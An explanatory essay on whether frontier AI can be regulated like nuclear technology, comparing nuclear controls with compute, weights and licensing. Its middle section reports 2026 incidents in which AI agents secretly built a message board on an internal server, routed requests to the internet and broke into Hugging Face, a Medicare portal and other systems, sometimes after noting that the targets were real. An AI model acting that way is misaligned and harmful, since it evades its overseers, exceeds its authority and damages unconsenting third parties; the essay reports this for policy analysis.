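# Can frontier AI research be paused or regulated like nuclear technology?

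## How nuclear technology is controlled and how frontier AI is made

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability yet reached. A handful of private companies make these models. During 2026, legislators, campaigners and the heads of some of those companies called for slowing, supervising or pausing the work. Nuclear technology is a common precedent in these proposals because governments have owned, licensed, inspected and negotiated over it since the 1940s. Judging the precedent requires knowing what governments control in nuclear technology and how companies make frontier models.

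### Fission, fuel and five kinds of control

Some heavy atoms split, or fission, when a neutron strikes them. Each fission releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. The operators of a power reactor keep the reaction steady, so that each fission leads on average to one more. In a bomb, each fission leads on average to more than one other, so the reaction grows. If every fission sets off two others, about 81 doublings would split as many atoms as a kilogram of uranium contains, and each doubling takes around a hundred-millionth of a second.

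A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the bomb's chain reaction, and very little of it occurs naturally. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235, which is fissile; nearly all the rest are the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, usually by passing uranium gas through long rows of fast-spinning centrifuges, each of which separates the two kinds a little further. Most power reactors need uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons designers want about 90 per cent.

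A country that enriches uranium for its power stations has already done most of the separation that a bomb requires. Ignoring losses, an enrichment plant that starts with the same 1,000 atoms has to remove about 825 of the heavier ones to reach 4 per cent, but only about 167 more to reach 90 per cent. The same machines can do both jobs. A bomb can also be made from plutonium, which forms inside a reactor when some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and which a chemical plant can extract from the spent fuel. Nuclear technology is therefore dual-use, meaning useful for both peaceful and dangerous purposes. Governments cannot simply ban the technology used to make bombs, because power stations depend on much of it too.

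They have relied on five kinds of control instead:

- State ownership. The US government built the first bombs itself, and a law of 1946 gave it a monopoly of fissile material and of the plants that produced it.
- Reactor licensing. Since 1954 American law has let private companies own reactors, but nobody may build or run one without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now grants the licences and inspects the plants.
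- Safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body that also promotes peaceful nuclear technology, keeps accounts of nuclear material and sends inspectors to check that no state diverts it to weapons.
- Export controls. The main supplier countries keep common lists of sensitive materials and equipment, and refuse sales or attach conditions to them.
- Limits on testing. A treaty of 1963 bans nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water; a treaty of 1996 would ban them everywhere but has not come into force.

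The international controls developed slowly. The IAEA dates from 1957, and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which most countries promise not to acquire such weapons, took effect only in 1970, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons*. The five controls apply to material, plants, equipment and explosions, and none of them outlaws research into fission as such.

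### From chips to a released model

Frontier AI also starts with equipment. Developers install specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, by the tens of thousands in data centres. A training run uses these chips to set the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The weights start out random. The training software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's guess at the next word fragment with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments.

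Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model, counted in operations (FLOP). For a training run there is a handy rule of thumb:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of text fragments

A model with 500 billion weights, trained on 20 trillion fragments, therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. (In designs that use only some of the weights for each fragment, only those weights count.) A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which a rule applies. The trained model is stored as a file. At two bytes per weight, this one would take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive, and anyone who copies the file has the model.

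Developers then train the model further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives full marks to an answer obtained by cheating, training makes the model more likely to cheat. At this stage companies often run the model as an agent, a program that issues commands on a computer, receives the results and continues over many steps towards a goal.

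The company then begins using the model internally, sometimes before training ends. Staff test it, write software with it and use it for automated AI research, in which AI systems build their successors. The last step is release. The company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, or it can publish them for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight.

A government could step in at any of these points.

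| Stage | What a government could do there |
| --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | License chip exports; keep a register of large data centres |
| Training run | Demand notice, or require permission, above a compute threshold |
| Stored weights | Set security standards against theft |
| Further training and internal use | Send in inspectors or outside testers; require reports of incidents |
| Release | Require approval; forbid the publication of some weights |
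| After release | Order a company to withdraw a model whose weights it has kept to itself |

The stage at which a rule applies affects which models it can reach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible for the break-in of July 2026 was a research model that the company never intended to release. A rule that required approval only before release would not have covered it. Open weights pose the opposite problem, since an order to the developer comes too late once other people hold copies. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) contains a benign example. The company, which hosts AI models and datasets, wanted to analyse the attack on its systems with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack code. It instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai,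 on its own machines, without needing permission from Z.ai or any government.

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, all private-sector companies, whereas states built the first nuclear weapons. The chief executives of these companies and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). China's developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which publish the weights of many of their models.

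### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure, but the company did not know whose system it was. Five days later OpenAI said publicly that its models were involved.

OpenAI traces the events back to training runs in May and June. Many of the agents in those runs had no internet access and no way to communicate with one another, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server. Agents discovered that they could use the server as a message board by leaving files for other agents to find, and that they could make it pass requests on to the internet. One internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with an outage of the server in early July did not know what it meant. Their staff rebuilt the server, which erased the message board, and cybersecurity tests resumed with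 fewer safeguards than OpenAI puts on its public products.

The test, ExploitGym, sets 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag". OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 account for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board, which an agent set up within hours of the restart. By 10 July an agent had found and shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet. On 11 and 12 July agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and gain administrator-level access to several clusters.

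METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that the message board had roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents took part in the attack. These figures are estimates because a small part of the activity is missing from METR's data, and its investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

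OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI stresses the search for solutions online, while METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the flags, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. It did not, and the break-in improved no agent's score. On either account, nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them wrote before joining in that doing so was probably unauthorised.

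The attack did limited harm. The agents took credentials and some private data, and copied part of a private evaluation dataset into a public one. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) relays a later finding that the agents reached no customer content except five datasets, which were apparently related to the tests. OpenAI says that its own customers' data was unaffected, although agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Schneier, a security specialist, thought the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have become an international crisis.

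Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of them had ended in unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was online. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

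Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. That seems fair enough for the research model. It is harder to accept for Opus 4.7, because in all four runs its written reasoning identified the target as real and it still carried on. Anthropic found no case of a model copying itself out or deliberately trying to escape its test environment.

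In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was looking up statistics, not taking part in a hacking exercise. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’*, the agent was asked to find public figures on government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, it exploited a flaw in the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public data, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or deleted anything.

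Both the intrusion and the delay in reporting it angered Australian politicians. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. The company emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach without that email. The company has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites.

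By early October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, and it still regarded the Hugging Face case as the most severe (IANS, *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents*, 2026). Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, which draws partly on Fortune, describes other incidents. One model used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something it needed, and another downloaded 147,451 rows from an organisation's non-public tables. Nolan (2026), also in Fortune, found that OpenAI confirmed its agents' takeover of a German wiki only after Reuters had reported it.

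This record is awkward for regulation because some victims depended on the developer to look for intrusions and then tell them. Hugging Face detected its intruders, but the Australian agency and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact did not. In a September poll cited by AP, 64 per cent of Americans already thought AI had been developing too fast. At the start of December, a group called Irreplaceable launched a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

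### Three questions that run together

People who compare AI with nuclear technology are often arguing about different things. Some are asking whether AI is as dangerous. The incidents of 2026 provide little evidence either way. Their known damage was to data, credentials, computer systems and, in one case, the contents of a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet, while the gravest warnings are about more capable systems that nobody has built yet. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the companies' pursuit of superintelligence, meaning AI beyond human level, was comparable to Russian roulette.

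Whether the same means could control AI depends on practical facts, not on how dangerous AI is. These facts include how many chips a training run needs, who can see them, and how easily someone can copy the weights. A technology deadlier than the bomb could escape all five nuclear controls, while a much less dangerous one could be easy to inspect. Nuclear accidents that happened despite state control show that the control was imperfect, but not how many more there would have been without it. They therefore don't establish Homeland Security Newswire's conclusion that neither regulation nor international cooperation would do much for AI safety.

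Nuclear controls are a poor guide to whether research can be stopped, because for the most part they never tried to stop it. Governments that gave up test explosions went on studying weapons by other means. An AI regime could copy the nuclear one faithfully and still allow research to continue. A short pause, however, may not need such controls. After the July break-in, OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs without a treaty or inspectors.

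## What the comparison with nuclear technology can and cannot show

People who say that AI is like nuclear technology may have any of four comparisons in mind, and each supports a different policy.

- Nuclear weapons. The claimed likeness is the scale of the danger, and the usual conclusions are that rival powers need treaties and that private companies should not be in charge. Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to a *Foreign Affairs* essay of September 2026 that Minval carried in Russian translation. Daalder, in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, objects that society asks nothing of a company whose own chief executive considers its technology comparably dangerous.
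- Nuclear power. Reactors are useful machines that can fail badly, and private companies run them under licence. Researchers on safety regulation use this likeness to argue for a national regulator with powers like those of the NRC.
- Fissile material. Here the likeness is a dangerous substance that someone has to keep track of, and the policies are inspection and export control. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both held up the IAEA as a model, as AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) recounts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that the most powerful systems may soon look less like aeroplanes or cars, which inspection and engineering standards can manage, and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon.
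- The Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first bombs. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, lists American examples. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended a similar programme for advanced AI in 2024, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

The Manhattan Project comparison supports racing, while the other three usually support restraint, so two officials can agree that AI is like nuclear technology and still want opposite policies.

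The comparison with fissile material also has two versions. Amodei compares the material to the trained model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares it to the advanced chips used to train the model, and proposes making access to them conditional on accepting regulation. How well the comparison holds depends a good deal on the version, because chips are hard to obtain while models are easy to copy.

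### The form of the argument

When someone uses the comparison to recommend a particular control, the argument usually runs like this:

1. Nuclear technology has some property P.
2. P is the reason that control C works there.
3. AI has P too.
4. So C would work for AI.

The IAEA's accounting of nuclear material works, roughly, because nobody can build a bomb without special material, the material is hard to make, and inspectors can detect and measure it. If frontier AI depends on an input with similar properties, accounting might work for it too.

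A difference between nuclear technology and AI weakens the argument for applying a nuclear control to AI only if it affects something that control relies on. Uranium is a metal and a model is a file of numbers, but that difference alone doesn't prevent a regulator from licensing the companies that handle them. A difference in radioactivity does matter for inspections, because radiation can help inspectors find hidden uranium but not hidden chips. Critics of the comparison often list differences, but such a list settles little unless they explain which control each difference would break.

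The argument can also fail at step 2, because a control may have worked for some other reason, or may not have worked very well. If AI lacks P, the argument fails, but its conclusion may still be true, because C might work for AI for a reason unrelated to nuclear technology. For example, governments require approval for new medicines, even though making them requires no scarce metal.

### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

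Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, and then followed up their reference lists. She included works that dealt mainly with AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear technology or its history. She excluded works that made no recommendations or didn't engage properly with a nuclear case or theory. These exclusions are reasonable for a review of lessons, but they favour writers who already thought nuclear history had some to offer, so the review can't be used to estimate how many experts accept the comparison.

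Hatz sorts them into four problem areas. One group studies the early years, especially from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the first bomb test in 1945. These writers disagree about secrecy. The physicist Leo Szilard, with whom Amodei has compared himself, tried to persuade his colleagues not to publish their work on fission. One study finds that he had limited or ambiguous success. Another, by Toby Ord, describes how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. Ord concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build a powerful system, because leaks would keep rivals close behind and leave little time for that work.

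A second group studies strategy between states. Its members tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole because AI has many uses besides weapons. A third group looks for models for international institutions and often returns to the IAEA, though most of its analyses stress how far that model falls short. The fourth and most optimistic group studies domestic safety rules. One of its proposals would require developers to show that certain risks lie below limits set in advance, a principle borrowed from reactor regulation.

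Hatz's main finding is that the comparison is useful even where nuclear policies cannot be copied, partly because it supplies concepts. Cold War strategists described how the superpowers deterred each other through mutual assured destruction. A group led by Dan Hendrycks has adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage the infrastructure it needs. Another team combined a model of arms races with one of patent races and found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

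Newspaper columnists borrow these concepts too. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth uses an image from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither can credibly threaten to strike a match, since both would burn, but each can behave in ways that make an accident more likely. Kluth thinks this fits the AI race better than the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players who meet repeatedly can learn to cooperate.

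The other two uses Hatz identifies both draw on failed plans, such as the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. These plans show negotiators what to avoid. They also make bolder options easier to consider, because they show that serious people once discussed remedies that would otherwise seem absurd.

Hatz argues that none of this requires the two technologies to be closely alike. That seems right for the bolder options, because Niels Bohr's appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control are a precedent for ambitious proposals, whatever AI turns out to be. The claim is less convincing for concepts and warnings. Deterrence by sabotage works only if each power can find and damage the other's data centres, and Ord's warning applies only if secrets leak from AI companies as they did from Los Alamos. Any policy based on either one requires checking step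 3 of the argument again.

### Software, chips and copies

The most common objection is that AI is software. In *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, published by the London policy institute Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) point out that bombs require materials with measurable signatures, and that routine inspections can detect tiny traces of them. They argue that AI is intangible and therefore difficult or impossible to contain. According to AI Frontiers, governments can keep other countries from getting enriched uranium, but AI has no equivalent input. Compute comes closest, yet Nvidia's advanced chips have reportedly reached China through large-scale smuggling, Chinese companies may in time learn to make their own, and better algorithms could reduce how many chips developers need.

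Belfield's case starts with the hardware. A frontier training run takes place in large, visible and very expensive buildings, and the chips in them come through an unusually narrow supply chain. Many steps in that chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' common list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He estimates that regulators could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest companies. He says the case would be weaker if the link between compute and capability broke down, algorithms became much better, or training could be spread across many sites.

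These positions conflict less than they appear to, because Afina and Lewis are right about the trained model and Belfield is right about the data centre. Smuggling would refute Belfield only if it moved enough chips to matter for a frontier training run. Nuclear safeguards have also been evaded. Afina and Lewis, who think highly of the IAEA's record, name Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception.

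The point about algorithms is more serious. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute needed for a given ability. If training methods keep improving, a limit on chips can hold back the most capable models for a while, but matching today's models will take fewer and fewer chips. A fixed compute threshold would then allow increasingly dangerous models through each year. A regulator could lower the threshold, but that would mean regulating many more developers.

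Copying is the difference that bears most clearly on P. Nuclear accounting works because nuclear material can't be copied. An inspector compares the material that entered a plant with what left and what remains, and a gap may mean that someone has taken material. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”. Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, adds that people can also transfer and adapt models.

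In this respect weights are more like a bomb design than like uranium. But a thief with a bomb design still needs uranium, while a thief with the weights needs only a computer that can run them. One of the works in Hatz's review supports controlling chips but concedes that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls. Amodei's version of the fissile-material comparison is therefore weak if it means that inspectors could account for models as they do for plutonium. It is stronger as a reason to guard the weights closely before anyone outside has a copy.

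### Private companies and general use

States still keep tight control of nuclear weapons, while frontier AI is built by private companies that have strong commercial motives and, according to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, move faster than governments can regulate. This difference matters more for some controls, such as treaties, because a president can bargain over warheads the government owns but needs legal power over several companies before promising to limit AI training. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast by LaRoche and Panda (2026), similarly concludes that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, as it was with nuclear weapons, and should come before international frameworks.

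Private development hardly distinguishes AI from nuclear power when it comes to licensing, because American lawmakers designed reactor licences for private owners. A licensing system for AI companies would follow that precedent.

A harder problem is that AI is a general-use technology. AI Frontiers notes that AI has applications in almost every sector, while nuclear plants supply less than a tenth of the world's energy. It compares AI to a supply of physics PhDs, which can also help a country build weapons but which nobody regulates like weapons. Controls on a technology that everyone uses cost more and provoke more opposition. They also need a way to separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones. Inspectors can do this fairly well for uranium by measuring its level of enrichment, but AI regulators have no such measurement. Belfield accepts that compute is only a proxy for danger, but defends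 using it because developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even released it.

He would apply his rules only to the largest training runs, which in 2024 a few companies carried out once or twice a year, so most uses of AI would be unaffected. He also points out that pharmaceuticals and chemicals have wide civilian uses yet are strictly controlled, including through international inspections of the chemical industry. That is a fair answer to the claim that general use rules out regulation, but it doesn't address models below his threshold.

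AI Frontiers also objects that a treaty keeping a country from the very best AI models might achieve little. Keeping a state from its first nuclear weapon achieves a great deal, because even a crude one transforms the country's position. The value of AI rises gradually with performance, and a slightly older open-weight model may be good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes. The article allows that superintelligence could change this by giving whoever got there first a lasting advantage, but regards the concept as ambiguous and unproven. People who fear a sudden leap at the frontier therefore have good reason to control the largest training runs, even if weaker models spread freely. That reason is much weaker for people who mainly fear misuse of the models already in circulation.

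### Disagreement about the danger

In June 2023, Stewart argued in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. He concluded from nuclear history that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and on what it consists of. Afina and Lewis wrote in the same month that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI, and worried that talk of catastrophe was drawing attention away from harms to minorities and other vulnerable groups.

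In the incidents of 2026, AI agents broke into real systems that nobody had told them to attack, a risk that was mostly speculative in 2023. The incidents don't show a path to catastrophe, and the *Foreign Affairs* essay expresses doubt that they will affect public opinion for long, because they did no large-scale damage and were far from most people's experience. It argues that AI has had no equivalent of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which turned fear into political action, but that waiting for one would be too dangerous.

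This difference affects whether governments will adopt a control more than whether the control would work. Even after Hiroshima, it took twelve years to establish the IAEA and 25 for the non-proliferation treaty to take effect. According to one study in Hatz's review, the treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. If that is right, a disaster alone might not bring about an AI agreement, and a shared interest might lead to one without a disaster.

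### How well the nuclear controls worked

Critics of the comparison disagree about the nuclear record, which is step 2 of the argument. Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful and doubt only that they would suit AI. The *Foreign Affairs* essay doubts that success. It concedes that President Kennedy predicted in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and that only nine have them now, but it attributes much of this to other causes.

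South Korea and Taiwan gave up early nuclear weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, which came with security guarantees and access to markets. Sweden and Switzerland found the bomb too expensive. Israeli air strikes destroyed the programmes of Iraq and Syria. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea wanted the bomb badly enough to withstand the pressure, and they got it. The essay also attributes part of the long absence of nuclear war to luck, citing a Soviet submarine that came close to using a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban missile crisis.

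These cases are good evidence that inspection alone doesn't stop a determined state. They are weaker evidence that inspection contributed little, because governments need to know about a secret programme before they can press anyone to end it. There is only one nuclear history, so nobody can compare it with one in which the IAEA didn't exist. For AI, this suggests that an inspection agency would probably need the backing of powerful states to be effective.

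### Who decides on a release

Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, an American security publication, compares the heads of AI companies to the American president. The president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone, or nearly so, to release a model that might contribute to harm on a very large scale. She finds the comparison useful because it draws attention to how much depends on one person. She also notes that Amodei, himself the head of an AI company, called in June for the government to have the power to stop the deployment of risky models.

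In her view, the president and company heads face different restraints. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach, the cabinet can invoke the 25th Amendment, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, whereas company heads answer to investors. She therefore wants binding rules for every company involved. Another difference supports her position. No American missile flies if the president declines to launch, but if one company declines to release a model, a competitor may release a similar one the next month. Requiring a second signature inside each company, as some nuclear states do for a launch, would therefore achieve less than a rule that applies to all companies.

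A release also differs from a nuclear launch because the harm from a model comes later and depends on what its users do with it, and many of them will do something useful. Gibbons quotes a line from the *Foreign Affairs* essay that there is "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability in the nuclear world.

Her other comparison concerns "surety", the US Defense Department's term for keeping weapons "safe, secure, and under positive control". Armed forces guard warheads to keep everyone else away from them, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. The companies have sometimes held back, as when Anthropic at first shared Claude Mythos 5 only with trusted users so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems. Government involvement doesn't guarantee more caution. When Anthropic would not drop its objections to certain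 uses in surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk, a step that courts have found unlawful.

Surety covers several tasks, and an AI company can do one well and another badly. It can keep its weights secret while selling access to millions of people, so it may control the file quite well and the use of it rather badly. It must also control what the model does on its own, a problem that warheads do not pose. Gibbons takes the Hugging Face break-in as her example. She goes too far in suggesting that the attack let the agents complete their task, since METR found that it improved no agent's score. Her broader conclusion, that guarding a weapon is easier than containing a system that looks for ways out, still holds. In the near term she asks for stricter test environments. Beyond that, she thinks governments may need to delay the release of more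 capable models and strictly limit AI systems that improve themselves.

### Two hard cases

The table compares enriched uranium with a data centre that has 100,000 advanced chips and a laptop that holds the published weights of a small model. It covers the properties that nuclear accounting relies on.

| Property | Enriched uranium | Data centre with 100,000 chips | Published weights on a laptop |
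| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few suppliers can provide it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspectors can count it | Yes, by weight | Yes, by chip | No, anyone can make more copies |
| Whoever passes it on has less of it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A simple measurement shows what it is suited for | Largely, from the level of enrichment | No | No |

The data centre does well on the first three. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible figure for recent hardware, the whole site could complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations in about 17 days. It would draw about 100 megawatts, so its owner could hardly hide it from the electricity company. A government can register such a site, restrict the sale of chips to it and send people to count them, so the comparison with fissile material is sound for these purposes.

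The comparison fails on the last row. The same chips can train a frontier model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and they look the same doing both. An enrichment plant is also dual-use, but an inspector can sample its uranium. An inspector who counts chips learns what their owner could do with them, but would need records of the computation, or a device that reports on it, to learn what the owner is actually doing. Nuclear accounting offers no ready-made version of either.

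Nuclear-style controls would not work on AI models small enough to run on a laptop. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes, which many laptops can hold in memory, and a copy costs almost nothing. Inspectors would have to search private computers for a file that is available all over the internet. The largest open-weight models are slightly easier to control, because one with 500 billion weights needs a powerful server to run at a useful speed. Chip controls could therefore limit how many people run such a model and how many copies each of them runs, but could not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

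Controls that apply before a model's weights are published may still reach a model that later runs on a laptop. A regulator could examine the model before its developer releases it. Afina and Lewis suggest a similar approach when they recommend the American system for approving food and drugs instead of the nuclear one. Their alternative is closer to nuclear practice than they acknowledge, because reactors also need a license in advance. The nuclear control they reject is the IAEA's tracking of material, and they are right to reject it for published weights.

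## The argument that governments must keep pace with AI research

A regulator who examines a model before its release must be able to find out what it can do, and needs the legal power to hold it back. Most governments lack at least one of these, which is why politicians and researchers so often say that governments must keep pace with AI research. The phrase can mean knowing what the newest models can do, being able to act before they cause harm, or having AI as capable as a rival country's. Wanting to match a rival is usually a reason to speed research up. The case for public oversight rests on knowledge and the ability to act, and runs roughly as follows:

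1. AI systems become more capable faster than legislators can write and apply laws.
2. Developers know much more about their models than regulators do.
3. Some of the harms that models could cause would be permanent.
4. Governments therefore need their own expertise and legal powers before a serious harm occurs.

Governments have much to prepare in advance because legislators cannot respond within weeks and regulators do not already know what developers know. Governments also cannot wait for an accident before legislating, because companies cannot repair every harm afterwards.

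### Why laws come late

In a 1980 book, the British scholar David Collingridge described one cause of the delay. While a technology is new and still easy to control, nobody knows enough about its possible harms to justify controlling it. Once the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By then people have built businesses and habits around the technology, and with AI they may also have downloaded the model's weights.

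Legal scholars use another term, the pacing problem, for technology developing faster and faster while legislatures deadlock, agencies take years to revise their rules, and courts take years to decide cases. This leaves some problems under rules written for older technology and others under no rules at all. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop its start-up because they feared it might destroy the Earth. The court refused an interim order, and a spokesperson said a decision on the merits could take several years.

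A faster legislature would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because it would still be acting on the same poor information. Proponents of the argument therefore want governments to have expertise as well as powers.

The European Union's AI Act has both problems. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a New York Times inquiry which found that the European Commission proposed the law in early 2021, 18 months before ChatGPT, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. Its powers over the most capable models took effect only on 2 August 2026. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before release in Europe, so it was unclear whether it covered the break-in at Hugging Face.

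The United States has no comparable federal law. Two members of Congress drafted a bipartisan bill in April 2026 to require safety testing. By late September that bill and dozens of others had stalled, and the chairman of the responsible House committee did not expect a vote on AI legislation until 2027. The Times article, which also appeared in The Indian Express as *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind*, calls the gap between policy and technology one of the widest ever, based on more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. The interviews are decent evidence of how the people involved see the gap, but they don't measure it.

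### What can change in 18 months

Suppose a legislature passes a law that takes effect after 18 months, the delay in the proposed SAFE AI Act. METR tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows over the delay by a factor of

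2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

METR (2026) estimates a doubling time of 196 days, or about seven months, for the whole series of models since 2019. METR had earlier suggested that progress since 2024 might be faster, with a doubling every three to five months, so the table also uses four months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Growth | A four-hour horizon becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
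| 4 months | 4.5 | about 23-fold | about 90 hours, over two working weeks |
| 7 months | about 2.6 | about 6-fold | about 24 hours, three working days |

The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. At three months it would be 64-fold, and at five months 12-fold.

METR's recent measurements don't show which row is closer. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, so METR needs longer tasks to measure stronger models. Once models succeed at almost everything in a test, their scores show that the time horizon is long but not whether it is 20 hours or 50, so a slowdown could look much the same as a further acceleration. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that METR has limited capacity and may measure a model some time after release or not at all.

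A single time-horizon figure also leaves out how uncertain the estimate is and how much it depends on the success rate chosen. METR estimated in 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of about 4 hours and 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the horizon fell to 27 minutes at 80 per cent success. METR attributed the main estimate's upper limit of over 20 hours to limited test data. The 50 per cent figure may suit a regulator worried about attackers, who can retry a failed attempt. It is much less useful to a hospital or a bank, which needs a model that rarely fails.

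Even so, the slower row is enough to support premise 1. Inspectors who prepared to test systems on half a day's work would face systems that can do three days' work. The AI Act took over five years to get from proposal to enforcement. At seven months per doubling, the horizon would double about nine times in that period, a 500-fold increase. These figures don't measure danger, since a horizon six times as long doesn't make a model six times as harmful, but they do suggest that a law listing particular abilities will become outdated.

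### What developers know first

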